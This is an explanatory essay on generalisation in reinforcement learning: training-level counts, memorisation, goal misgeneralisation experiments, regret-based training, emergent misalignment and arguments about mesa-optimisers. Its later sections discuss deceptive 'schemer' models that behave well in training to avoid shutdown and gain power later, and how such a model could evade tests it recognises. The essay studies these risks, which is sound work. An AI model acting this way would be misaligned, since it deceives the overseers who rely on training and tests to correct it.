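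Every agent in the main experiment trained for 256 million steps, so the agents differed in the variety of their experience, not the amount. The agents with unlimited levels saw about 2 million levels, most of them only once. An agent that played as many episodes on 100 levels would have played each level about 20,000 times. The percentages of levels solved by a small three-layer network and a deeper one were as follows.

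| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, unseen levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

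With 100 levels, both networks had a gap of about 33 percentage points. With 4,000 levels, the deeper network's gap was almost zero, while the small network's was still 12 points. So the number of levels an agent needs depends on the network as well as the game.

A score of 67% on unseen levels is also less impressive because many levels are easy. In a later version of CoinRun, agents trained with their observations blanked out still earned half of the maximum reward. The two versions differ in difficulty, so this is only a rough baseline.

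Other games needed more levels. In randomly generated mazes where the agent saw only nearby squares, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% and 87%, and the gap between training mazes and new ones disappeared only at about 128,000.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to the 16 games of Procgen, with agents trained for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents strongly overfitted small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. Larger networks learned faster and generalised better.

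The researchers also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, where finishing one level leads to the next, roughly as in an Atari game. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order at test time showed that they had learned almost nothing about levels in general. A rising score on a fixed sequence can therefore be a poor measure of general skill.

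Training on more levels can improve even the training score. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins per level, the average training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. The CoinRun and Procgen papers both attribute such rises to an implicit curriculum, in which a large set includes easy levels that teach the agent skills it can use on harder ones. When Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues trained agents on a single hard level in each of eight Procgen games, the agents averaged no reward after 200 million steps.

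### Agents that memorise levels

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in mazes to collect objects with positive rewards and avoid objects with negative ones. The maximum reward per episode was always 2.1. They compared convolutional networks with fully connected ones, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. On the simplest mazes, the best agents of both types earned 2.1 in training however many levels they trained on, but their rewards on unseen levels varied widely.

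| Training levels | Fully connected network, unseen levels | Convolutional network, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

To test how much the agents could memorise, the researchers flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability one half. Each level kept the same flips whenever it came up again, so an agent could learn them only level by level. With up to 1,000 training levels, both types of network earned a reward of at least 2.0. With 10,000, they earned 1.3 and 1.2, well above an untrained agent, whose expected reward is negative. Both inevitably did badly on unseen levels with the ordinary rewards.

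A larger convolutional network memorised more than the fully connected network, earning 1.6 on the 10,000 random levels, but it also generalised better. After training on 100 ordinary levels, it earned 1.4 on unseen ones, compared with 0.9 for the fully connected network. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, which suits mazes where an object is worth the same wherever it lies. Experiments with random labels showed the same pattern in image classifiers, where the result also depended on how well the network's bias matched the task.

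Memorising also becomes harder as the number of levels grows. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes similar tests with partly random rewards. An agent trained on one seed memorised these rewards easily, but an agent trained on 100 seeds could not, and it followed the true reward for as long as any of that signal remained.

Marty and colleagues' description-length formula suggests why. As an invented example, if memorising takes 50 bits per level and the general rule takes 50,000 bits in total, the rule gives the shorter description only when there are more than 1,000 levels.

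Before these studies, researchers often tried to detect memorisation by adding randomness to the training environment. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues tested two common methods, random starting positions and "sticky" actions, which sometimes repeat the agent's previous move. Agents that failed on new mazes still scored highly on the training mazes with either method. A convolutional network can handle small deviations from a route it has learned, so its memorisation is more robust than a table's, and detecting it requires testing on new levels.

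### Why the best training policy can fail on a new level

Some overfitted agents do worse than chance. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), agents trained on a single level of a game called Zelda came close to the maximum score there, but on other levels they often scored below an agent that moved at random. Unfamiliarity with the new levels does not fully explain this, because the random agent has no information about them either.

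In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue that a limited training set has the same effect as partial observability, where the observations leave out something the agent needs to know, such as the value of a face-down card. Many possible environments are identical on all the training levels but differ on the new one, and the agent cannot tell which of them it is in. They call this implicit partial observability because the screen may show everything the agent needs to act well, but the agent has not learned how to interpret it.

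Their demonstration is a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and names one of ten categories. A correct answer ends the episode. After a wrong answer, the agent loses 1 point and guesses again about the same picture, up to 20 times.

Suppose the training data leave three possible labels for a new picture: shirt with probability 0.6, coat with 0.3 and pullover with 0.1. An agent that always answers "shirt" is right on the first guess 60% of the time and otherwise makes 20 wrong guesses, so it averages 8. An agent that works by elimination tries shirt, then coat, then pullover, and averages $0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.5$ wrong guesses.

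An agent without memory cannot eliminate anything, but it can answer at random. If it names a label with probability $\pi$, it needs $1/\pi$ guesses on average when that label is correct, and all but the last are wrong. Its expected number of wrong guesses is therefore

$$\sum_y \frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)} - 1,$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability that label $y$ is correct. This is smallest when $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p(y)}$, which here means answering shirt 47% of the time, coat 33% and pullover 19%.

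| Strategy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always the most likely label | 8 |
| Uniformly at random | 2 |
| At random, in proportion to $p$ | 2 |
| At random, in proportion to $\sqrt{p}$ | 1.7 |
| Most likely label first, then uniformly at random | 1.2 |
| Elimination | 0.5 |

The figures for random guessing ignore the limit of 20, which hardly affects them. If only the first guess counted, as in ordinary classification, always naming the most likely label would be the best strategy. It is the worst in the table because an agent whose first guess is wrong repeats that guess for the rest of the episode.

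Ghosh and colleagues trained a deep Q-network to label 10,000 pictures, with further guesses allowed after an error. Once the agent knows every training label, its best policy is to give the same answer on every guess at a picture, so it gets no training in changing its answer after an error. The network learned this policy. On new pictures it did worse than two variants with the same training performance, one that guessed at random after a first error and one that worked by elimination.

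The problem can arise even if a policy is optimal in nearly every environment that fits the data. Suppose that pressing a button gives a reward of 1 per step in 99% of those environments and −199 per step in the other 1%, while waiting gives 0. Always pressing is optimal with probability 99%, but its average reward is $0.99 - 1.99 = -1$ per step. Pressing half the time at random averages −0.5, and never pressing averages 0.

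Ghosh and colleagues applied the idea to Procgen by training four policies on overlapping random samples of the 200 training levels, penalising each for disagreeing with a policy that combined all four. For each action, the combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. An action that only one policy favours therefore stays available. The method beat PPO on unseen levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it on BigFish. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO's score on unseen levels fell during training to below that of the untrained policy, but the combined method avoided this. An ordinary group of policies without the penalty also beat PPO, though by less, so some of the gain comes from using several networks.

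This account also helps explain an earlier finding by Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues that, with 500 CoinRun levels, making actions more random in training improved generalisation more than penalising large weights or masking parts of the screen did. But they trained the more random agents for 512 million steps, twice as long as the agents with the weight penalty, which may account for part of the difference. The right amount of randomness also depends on what the agent is unsure about, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that a general-purpose preference for random actions can fail badly.

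### Unseen levels in 2025 and 2026

In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots in a few environments with different physics. Agents trained with ordinary PPO did well in those environments but much worse in new ones. Their method adds an outer loop that adjusts the training reward to improve the agent's total score in separate validation environments. Agents trained this way did about as well in new environments as agents trained directly on both the training and validation environments, although the method uses only a single score from each validation run.

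In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin, Elbers and colleagues (2025) also used scores from additional levels. They trained 3,000 CoinRun agents on 20 levels each, scored them on 500 unseen levels, and trained a second network to predict those scores from an agent's weights alone. Agents that also trained to raise the predicted score generalised better than agents trained with standard PPO. Each of the 3,000 agents trained for only 150,000 steps, less than a thousandth of the 2018 figure, so the result is weak evidence of how many levels a fully trained agent needs.

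In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained agents entirely inside a world model, a network that predicts the next screen from recent screens and actions. The world model had learned from recorded play on a variety of Procgen levels. The agents practised more often from starting points where they had done better than they had predicted. On unseen levels of seven games, the agents outperformed earlier methods that learn from recorded data. A world model can generate far more practice than the recordings contain, but it also has to generalise from the levels in those recordings.

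### The cost of learning from scratch

If a game generates a new world for every episode, memorising stops being useful, and the main constraint is the total amount of experience. Craftax is a survival game of this kind, in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights enemies. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) introduced it with an easier version, Craftax-Classic, on which PPO reaches about 90% of the maximum reward after a billion steps. Those steps take under an hour on a single graphics processor.

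The last few skills take much longer. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes a PPO agent that trained on Craftax-Classic for 100 billion steps. Its gains started to fade at around 10 billion steps, when it collected a diamond, one of the two hardest achievements, in 35% of new episodes. Those episodes averaged 944 steps, so 10 billion steps is about 10 million episodes.

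Cornelisse (September 2026) estimates that learning Craftax from scratch takes 20 billion steps. At the speed reported for Craftax-Classic, a computer would run that many steps in less than a day, but a robot taking one step per second would need more than 600 years.

PPO discards each batch of experience after a few updates, so these figures are not a minimum. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (2025) reports an agent that also trains inside a learned world model. After a million steps in Craftax-Classic, it earned 69.7% of the maximum reward, compared with 65.0% for human players. PPO scores much higher with a thousand times as much experience.

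### Starting from a pretrained language model

All these agents start from random weights, so they have to learn from the game that, for example, trees supply wood. A language model has already trained on a vast amount of text and may know such things before it starts playing. In *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (2026), researchers ask a language model to write a Craftax policy as a program instead of training a network to play. They instruct it not to use 12,288 of the game's random seeds, which they reserve for the final evaluation. A program needs this held-out test as much as a network does, because it can also contain memorised routes.

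Reinforcement learning can also start from the weights of a trained language model. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly rewarded a model for correct answers to a single problem. The model had 1.5 billion weights and had already trained on mathematical text. Its score on 500 other problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, about the same as after training on a set of 1,200 problems that included this one. The score kept rising long after the model had learned to solve the training problem almost every time.

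By the counting argument, one solved problem rules out almost none of the ways to answer the other 500. The model's preference for correct answers must have come mostly from its starting weights, and so from its earlier training on text, rather than from that one problem.

Critics object that such training mostly draws out abilities the model already has and teaches it little that is new. Wang and colleagues' results partly support this. By their estimate, 29.0 of the 37.6 percentage points came from giving answers in the expected format.

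Yue, Chen and colleagues tested the objection more broadly in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave models many attempts at each problem. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved more. For instance, a model that gets a problem right in 10% of attempts has a 99.5% chance of at least one success in 50. Training that raises the 10% to 80% greatly improves the first-attempt score, but the model could already solve the problem.

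Even on this view, the training generalises, because rewarding the model on one problem makes it more reliable on hundreds of others. But it does so by making the model more likely to use a skill it learned in pretraining. An agent that starts Craftax with random weights has no such skill, so the single-problem result gives no reason to expect that it could learn the game from one world.

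## Which of the policies that fit the reward gets learned

More training levels help an agent learn the intended policy only if that policy and the alternatives earn different rewards on some of them. In CoinRun the coin is always at the far right, so running to the coin and running to the right-hand end earn the same reward on every level, however many there are. Which of the two an agent learns therefore depends on its inductive bias and on chance.

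Suppose someone moves the coin to the middle of a level. An agent that relies on a table fails, as it does on any unseen level, without heading anywhere in particular. An agent that relies on a network may still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but run straight past the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent behaves competently in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one its designers meant the reward to teach.

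### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained PPO agents on game levels with a coin at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin placed at random. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that behaves like this might have learned to move right or to look for the wall where the coin used to be. To find out which, the researchers made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. The critic's value estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Although both were trained on the same rewards, the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to being near the wall.

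Agents were much more likely to pursue the coin when 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, and even more likely at higher percentages. In a maze game, agents trained with cheese always in the top right corner likewise went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In a third game, agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys. They trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. When tested on levels with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect all the keys, although they could use only half of them.

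Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal way to tell a wrong goal from a plain failure. It compares two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. One averages over possible goals $R$, weighted by a prior $\eta$:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R \eta(R)\,p(\tau \mid R).$$

The second explanation averages in the same way over fixed rules for choosing moves. If the test reward is low and the first explanation gives the path a higher probability than the second does, the agent is pursuing a wrong goal. Both probabilities were computed on a small grid. In the table, a lower score means a more probable path.

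| Behaviour after the change | Score if it has a goal | Score if it follows a fixed rule | Probability that it has a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Knows one memorised route and moves at random elsewhere | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second row shows how a lookup table would behave. The calculation needs a prior over all possible goals, so it is impractical for larger environments.

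*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition to any learning system. Under this definition, the model must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would make it do the task well. The model does not need to represent a goal internally.

One example is a grid game in which the agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point for each collision with a monster. A shield destroys the next monster that hits the agent. In 25-step episodes, monsters are almost always present, so collecting shields is a good policy. When agents trained on these episodes played for 200 steps, they kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters, and gathered fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

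In another example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order, and during training a partner often showed it the correct order. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that used a wrong order, the agent kept following it and did far worse than a random policy, even though its observations included the penalties. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. The same kind of failure can occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten sample dialogues in which the model asked for two unknown numbers before evaluating an expression. When given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher asked what 6 was.

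Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to exhibit the failure, though nobody built the sphere-visiting agent for that purpose. They point out that such designed examples provide little evidence of how common goal misgeneralisation is.

### How the random seed changes the goal

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

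Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and reached a different explanation. The network receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel and get the same reward.

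The agents in each experiment differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels. Most of the first 100 preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to a yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained another 100 agents with a plain black background and tested them with a red line and a green line. Roughly as many of these agents preferred red as preferred green, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line, so the colour channel explains much, but not all, of the behaviour.

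In a further experiment, 512 agents learned to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels. Only one of them remained competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Developers who train a large model once cannot tell from that run whether its behaviour is typical of the training method or an outlier.

Brown and Young (2026) looked for patterns across 108 maze agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent learned to reach one object, and 96 of them then learned to reach a second. The researchers tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, whose features included one colour and two shapes that had never appeared in training.

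Training gave the agents no reason to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects. To measure consistency, Brown and Young gave each object a score $s$ and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

An object that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being chosen over it. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

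Shape generally influenced these agents' choices more than colour did, unlike in the yellow-line experiment. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agents came to value that feature more, and they valued the second goal's new feature much less than they would have otherwise. So the order of the stages could change which objects an agent preferred at the end. Similarly, in the linear example with mislabelled images, a shared weight that changed early left less for the other weights to learn.

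### When bias outweighs reward

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who has studied the maze agents, objects to one possible reading of these findings, that training first finds the policies with the highest reward and inductive bias then picks one of them. He points to experiments in which Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner during training and varied the size of the region. Larger regions made the agents better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but the agents still used location as a guide until the region was quite large.

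Turner considers a region of 5 by 5 squares. Going to the corner no longer maximises the training reward, because the cheese is often not there. If bias only broke ties, training should always produce agents that go to the cheese, but the agents did not reliably go to either the cheese or the corner. Turner concludes that the network had learned several goals, whose influence on its behaviour depends on the situation, such as whether the cheese is near. Not all of these goals would maximise reward if pursued alone.

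One reply to Turner was that hardly anyone holds the tie-breaking view, since it implies that a policy that memorised the training data would nearly always be learned. But anyone who gives this reply accepts Turner's main point, that bias does more than break ties.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show how much reward a policy can lose by pursuing the wrong goal and still be learned. They call a level distinguishing if a policy can be optimal there for the wrong goal but not for the right one. Suppose total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy with the wrong goal can be optimal on all the other levels, and it loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average reward is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. If training can end with any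 policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, it can end with this one whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$.

One proposal is to choose training levels by regret, which is the highest reward possible on a level minus the reward the agent gets. A second program looks for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. If the agent can tell which level it is on, some policy is optimal on every level and so has zero regret on all of them. A policy whose worst regret is within $\varepsilon$ of zero therefore gets within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible reward on every level, including distinguishing levels that were rare in training.

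Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the method on three grid games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. Agents trained in the ordinary way, on randomly drawn levels, learned the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in two of the games and 1% in the third, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general threshold. In the game where the cheese was usually in the corner, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the right goal at 1%.

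The best of these methods edited existing levels to create similar ones and calculated the highest possible reward exactly. It was robust in all three games at every positive share tested. Such an exact calculation is rarely available outside small games. When the method had to estimate the highest reward from the agent's own past scores, it did worse than ordinary training on a game with keys and chests, where high scores seldom occur by chance. If the training distribution contains no distinguishing levels, the method can work only if its edits create some.

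Exact ties are possible too, and they need not stay even. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a model that follows policy $i$ with probability $w_i$. The policies stay fixed, and training changes only the probabilities. Each $w_i$ is proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$, where the numbers $\eta_i$ are the parameters. If policy $i$ earns $r_i$ on average and the whole mixture earns $\bar r$, following the gradient of the reward changes the parameters at the rate

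$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

Policies that earn less than the best eventually disappear. For two policies $i$ and $j$ that both earn the highest reward $r^*$, subtracting their rates gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_i}{w_j} = (w_i - w_j)(r^* - \bar r).$$

This is positive if $w_i$ is larger than $w_j$, so the policy that starts ahead increases its lead. Suppose two policies earn 1 and start at 50% and 30%, while a third earns 0 and starts at 20%. By the time the third has fallen to 1%, the other two are at about 78% and 21%. Training has more than doubled the ratio of their probabilities, even though they earn the same reward.

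Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to answer as one of two characters, each about half the time. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the opposite. Reinforcement learning on A questions made the model almost always answer as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the questions differed only in their labels. This supports the first result, that lower-reward policies disappear, but does not test the second, because Alice and Bob earned different rewards. A network's policies also share weights, so in practice training changes the policies themselves as well as their probabilities.

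### General and narrow solutions in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, also leaves open which behaviour a language model learns. Suppose every example in the dataset is bad medical advice. A model can fit the examples by giving bad advice only about medicine, or by giving harmful answers on all topics. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, the models often gave harmful answers to unrelated questions as well, a result known as emergent misalignment.

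Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found in 2026 that the general solution was much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). Soligo, Turner and colleagues had reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets changed internally in nearly the same direction. The similarity was mostly above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

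Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning-rate schedule while training a model on risky financial advice. No run produced a model that was clearly less harmful on other topics and fit the training data at least as well. We would expect this if the general solution is easier to reach. But the search was limited, and the researchers note that all the runs may have ended in the same solution.

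Researchers still disagree about how general the "general" solution is. Li, Dai and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, 2026) used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how far 822 user prompts lay from the centre of the fine-tuning prompts. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure comes from grouping the prompts by distance and using the best-fitting layer for each model.

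Format also mattered, since training on the same content as code instead of advice reduced harmful answers by 52.5% on average. In one model, the internal changes from training on medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, as Soligo and colleagues' result would suggest, but the changes from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model more harmful.

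This fits the update-kernel account of learning, in which a training step changes predictions most at inputs the model already represents similarly to the training example. On that account, the effects of training on bad medical advice spread more easily to other requests for advice than to dissimilar prompts, so the learned solution can be broader than the training data but still far from universal.

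Measurements of these effects are also easy to distort. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few examples of good behaviour seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, mainly because the datasets differed in response length. Once the researchers equalised the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. Any claim that one solution is easier to learn therefore needs to hold across datasets that differ in superficial features such as response length.

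### From compression to learned search

A policy can store its responses or compute them as it runs. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) argues that a bias towards short descriptions favours the second kind. The paper calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an explicit objective. A trained network that does this is a mesa-optimiser, and its objective may differ from the one used in training.

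Their example is a long maze. A list of every turn takes many bits to write down, but a general procedure for finding a path is short. A learner looking for the shortest program could therefore find the general procedure even if it trained on only one maze. A table learns the output for each input separately, so it never searches.

They also argue that varied environments favour search, and illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose there are $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has $P$ bits of optimisation to spend, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Building a search procedure worth $x$ bits in every situation costs $f(x)$, and training divides the rest among the $N$ situations. The best choice of $x$ maximises

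$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $P$ is 10,000 and $f(x)$ is $x^2$. With 10 situations, the best $x$ is 5, so search supplies 5 of about 1,000 bits in each situation. With 100 situations, it supplies 50 of 125 bits in each. With 200 or more, search uses the whole budget. The advantage of search comes largely from the assumption that nothing learned in one situation helps in another. If situations share features, as levels of a game do, a network can learn responses that work in many of them without searching.

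Goal misgeneralisation is not evidence of learned search. An agent could run past a coin simply because its weights make it move right, and Langosco and colleagues say their experiments do not demonstrate learned search.

Searching takes time before every action, whereas looking up a stored answer can be fast. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a penalty on running time to discourage search and a penalty on description length to favour it. They also conjecture that the smallest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimiser. Taken to the extreme, a preference for speed alone leads to a giant lookup table that stores the right response for each situation.

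Evan Hubinger later argued that fast programs might not be safe. Some collections of tasks may be so varied that the smallest circuit for all of them has to search for a good policy for each task and then run it. If that search ever returns a deceptive policy, the smallest circuit will behave deceptively too. A commenter doubted the premise, because a program could identify the task and run a policy prepared in advance, which would be faster than searching for one. Hubinger replied that a table of prepared policies would be too large to count as a small circuit, and that for some sets of tasks even finding the right entry could take too long.

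The number of layers in a neural network limits how long it can search before each output, and the number of weights limits how much it can store. Hubinger and colleagues note that a network has more time to search if it can save intermediate results from one step to the next.

In *Inductive biases stick around*, Hubinger (2019, posting as evhub) argued that the pressure to compress strengthens as networks grow. His evidence was double descent, the finding that test error can fall again as networks grow past the size needed to fit the training data. Among networks that fit that data perfectly, the larger ones often generalise better. Since they all fit it equally well, the improvement must come from the inductive bias of training. If that bias is roughly towards simplicity, larger networks compute simpler functions, and the argument for learned search becomes stronger with scale.

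The post drew several objections:

- A commenter called samsamoa pointed out that double descent appears only when training continues far longer than necessary. If researchers stop once the score on held-out data no longer improves, larger models simply do better throughout.
- Rohin Shah thought it more likely that something odd was happening in double descent than that larger models were simpler. He also expected powerful AI systems to have too few parameters to fit all their data, in which case the argument would not apply to them. He did not regard this as ruling out learned search, since humans are in the same position.
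- John Maxwell objected that "simple" had two meanings. A tall square wave has a short description but is not smooth, while a random walk has a long description and, in his view, is smooth. If gradient descent prefers smooth functions, that gives little reason to expect it to find short search procedures.

Maxwell's point is the most damaging, and Teney and colleagues' experiments support it, because ReLU networks were slow to learn addition modulo 27. Small weights may explain double descent in linear learners, but having small weights is not the same as being a short program. So better generalisation in larger networks is evidence of a useful bias, but not specifically of a bias towards search.

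### Counting deceptive models

The most serious worry about wrong goals is that a model may hide them. Shah and colleagues describe two very capable systems, one that does its task as its designers intended and another that has a different goal but knows its developers may shut it down if it behaves badly. Both behave identically in training, so they get the same reward. Models of the second kind are called deceptive models, or schemers.

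One reason to expect schemers, models that perform well in training so that they can gain power later, is that there may be so many possible ones. Almost any ambitious long-term goal could give a model a reason to scheme, while far fewer goals are ones that designers want. The post *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general argument that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, an X is much more likely. Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, thinks a fairly large part of the case for expecting schemers comes down to some version of this argument.

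Hubinger makes a related argument from simplicity. For a complicated enough task, the shortest program that performs well is probably a powerful optimiser with a simple objective. Performing well in training would further many simple objectives, most of which are not what the designers want, so the simplest successful program is unlikely to have the intended goal. Carlsmith finds the simplicity argument less persuasive than the counting argument, partly because the savings in complexity seem "quite small". How much a small saving matters depends on the prior. If each extra bit halves a function's probability, a function that is ten bits simpler is 1,024 times as likely.

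In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reject the counting argument because it ignores how training makes some possibilities more likely than others. The same counting would predict that neural networks cannot generalise. In the seven-box example, only about one in 3.6 billion of the functions that fit the training labels gets at least 56 of the other 64 forms right, yet trained networks do far better than chance on simple targets.

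Some people who disagree with Belrose and Pope on other points accept this criticism. One commenter called the strict version of the counting argument very weak because it treats all goals as equally likely, and thought a looser version, without an exact count, was still only weak evidence.

Another answer is that overfitting is less of a problem than it used to be because researchers learned how to avoid it. On this view, the improvement does not show that expecting overfitting was unreasonable, and nobody yet has comparable techniques for preventing scheming. This is partly right, since researchers selected today's architectures because they generalise well. But networks with randomly chosen weights that happen to fit the training data do better than chance on new inputs, even without special measures against overfitting.

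Defenders can also count weight settings instead of functions, which answers the objection in principle. The argument then requires schemers to occupy more of the weight space than models with the intended goal, or to be easier for gradient descent to reach, and nobody has measured either. The number of possible goals doesn't determine which one a network learns, just as the number of memorising functions didn't determine whether networks memorise.

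Carlsmith also considers arguments about the path of training. Gradient descent might happen to give a model an ambitious goal that extends beyond the current task. Once the model understood its situation, that goal would give it a reason to earn high reward, so training would no longer push against the goal. Carlsmith thinks many of these more specific arguments also rely on counting, because the worry is greatest if a large share of the goals that training might produce would lead to scheming.

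The experiments with mazes and coins offer some evidence against treating all goals as equally likely. Many goals fitted the agents' training, but the agents mostly followed a few conspicuous features, such as a direction, a location, a shape or a colour channel. Training on a small share of levels that distinguished these features from the intended goal often corrected the agents. But those agents were not modelling their own training. Choosing levels by regret works only where the wrong goal lowers reward, so it would fail on a deceptive model that performed well on any level it recognised as training. To expose that model's goal, developers would need a test that it mistook for real use.

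## Whether varied reinforcement learning favours strategies shared across environments

Developers usually train a language model by reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, and the model uses the same weights for all of them. A habit that earns reward on one kind of task can therefore become more common on the others. Reward-seeking might spread this way, because a model can raise its score on almost any task by working out which outputs the automated grader will score highly.

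### A thousand updates

Suppose a training run makes 1,000 updates, spread evenly over $N$ environments. Each environment has a skill that is useful only there, and one strategy works in all of them.

| Environments | Updates to each separate skill | Updates to the shared strategy in a network | Updates to the strategy's entry for each environment in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | up to 1,000 | up to 1,000 |
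| 10 | 100 | up to 1,000 | up to 100 |
| 100 | 10 | up to 1,000 | up to 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | up to 1,000 | up to 1 |

The figures for the shared strategy are upper limits because an update strengthens the strategy only if the agent used it. In a network, training across varied environments weakens the skills specific to each one but leaves the shared strategy as strong as before. If the agent uses a table with separate entries for each environment, it has to learn the strategy again in each one, so the shared strategy has no advantage.

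Real networks lie between these extremes. If each update in one environment has a fraction $c$ of its effect in every other, the strategy receives the equivalent of

$$\frac{1{,}000}{N}\,\bigl[1 + c(N-1)\bigr]$$

updates in each environment. With 100 environments and $c = 0.1$ that is 109, compared with 10 for a separate skill. The fraction $c$ plays the part of the update kernel between environments, and setting it to 0 gives the table.

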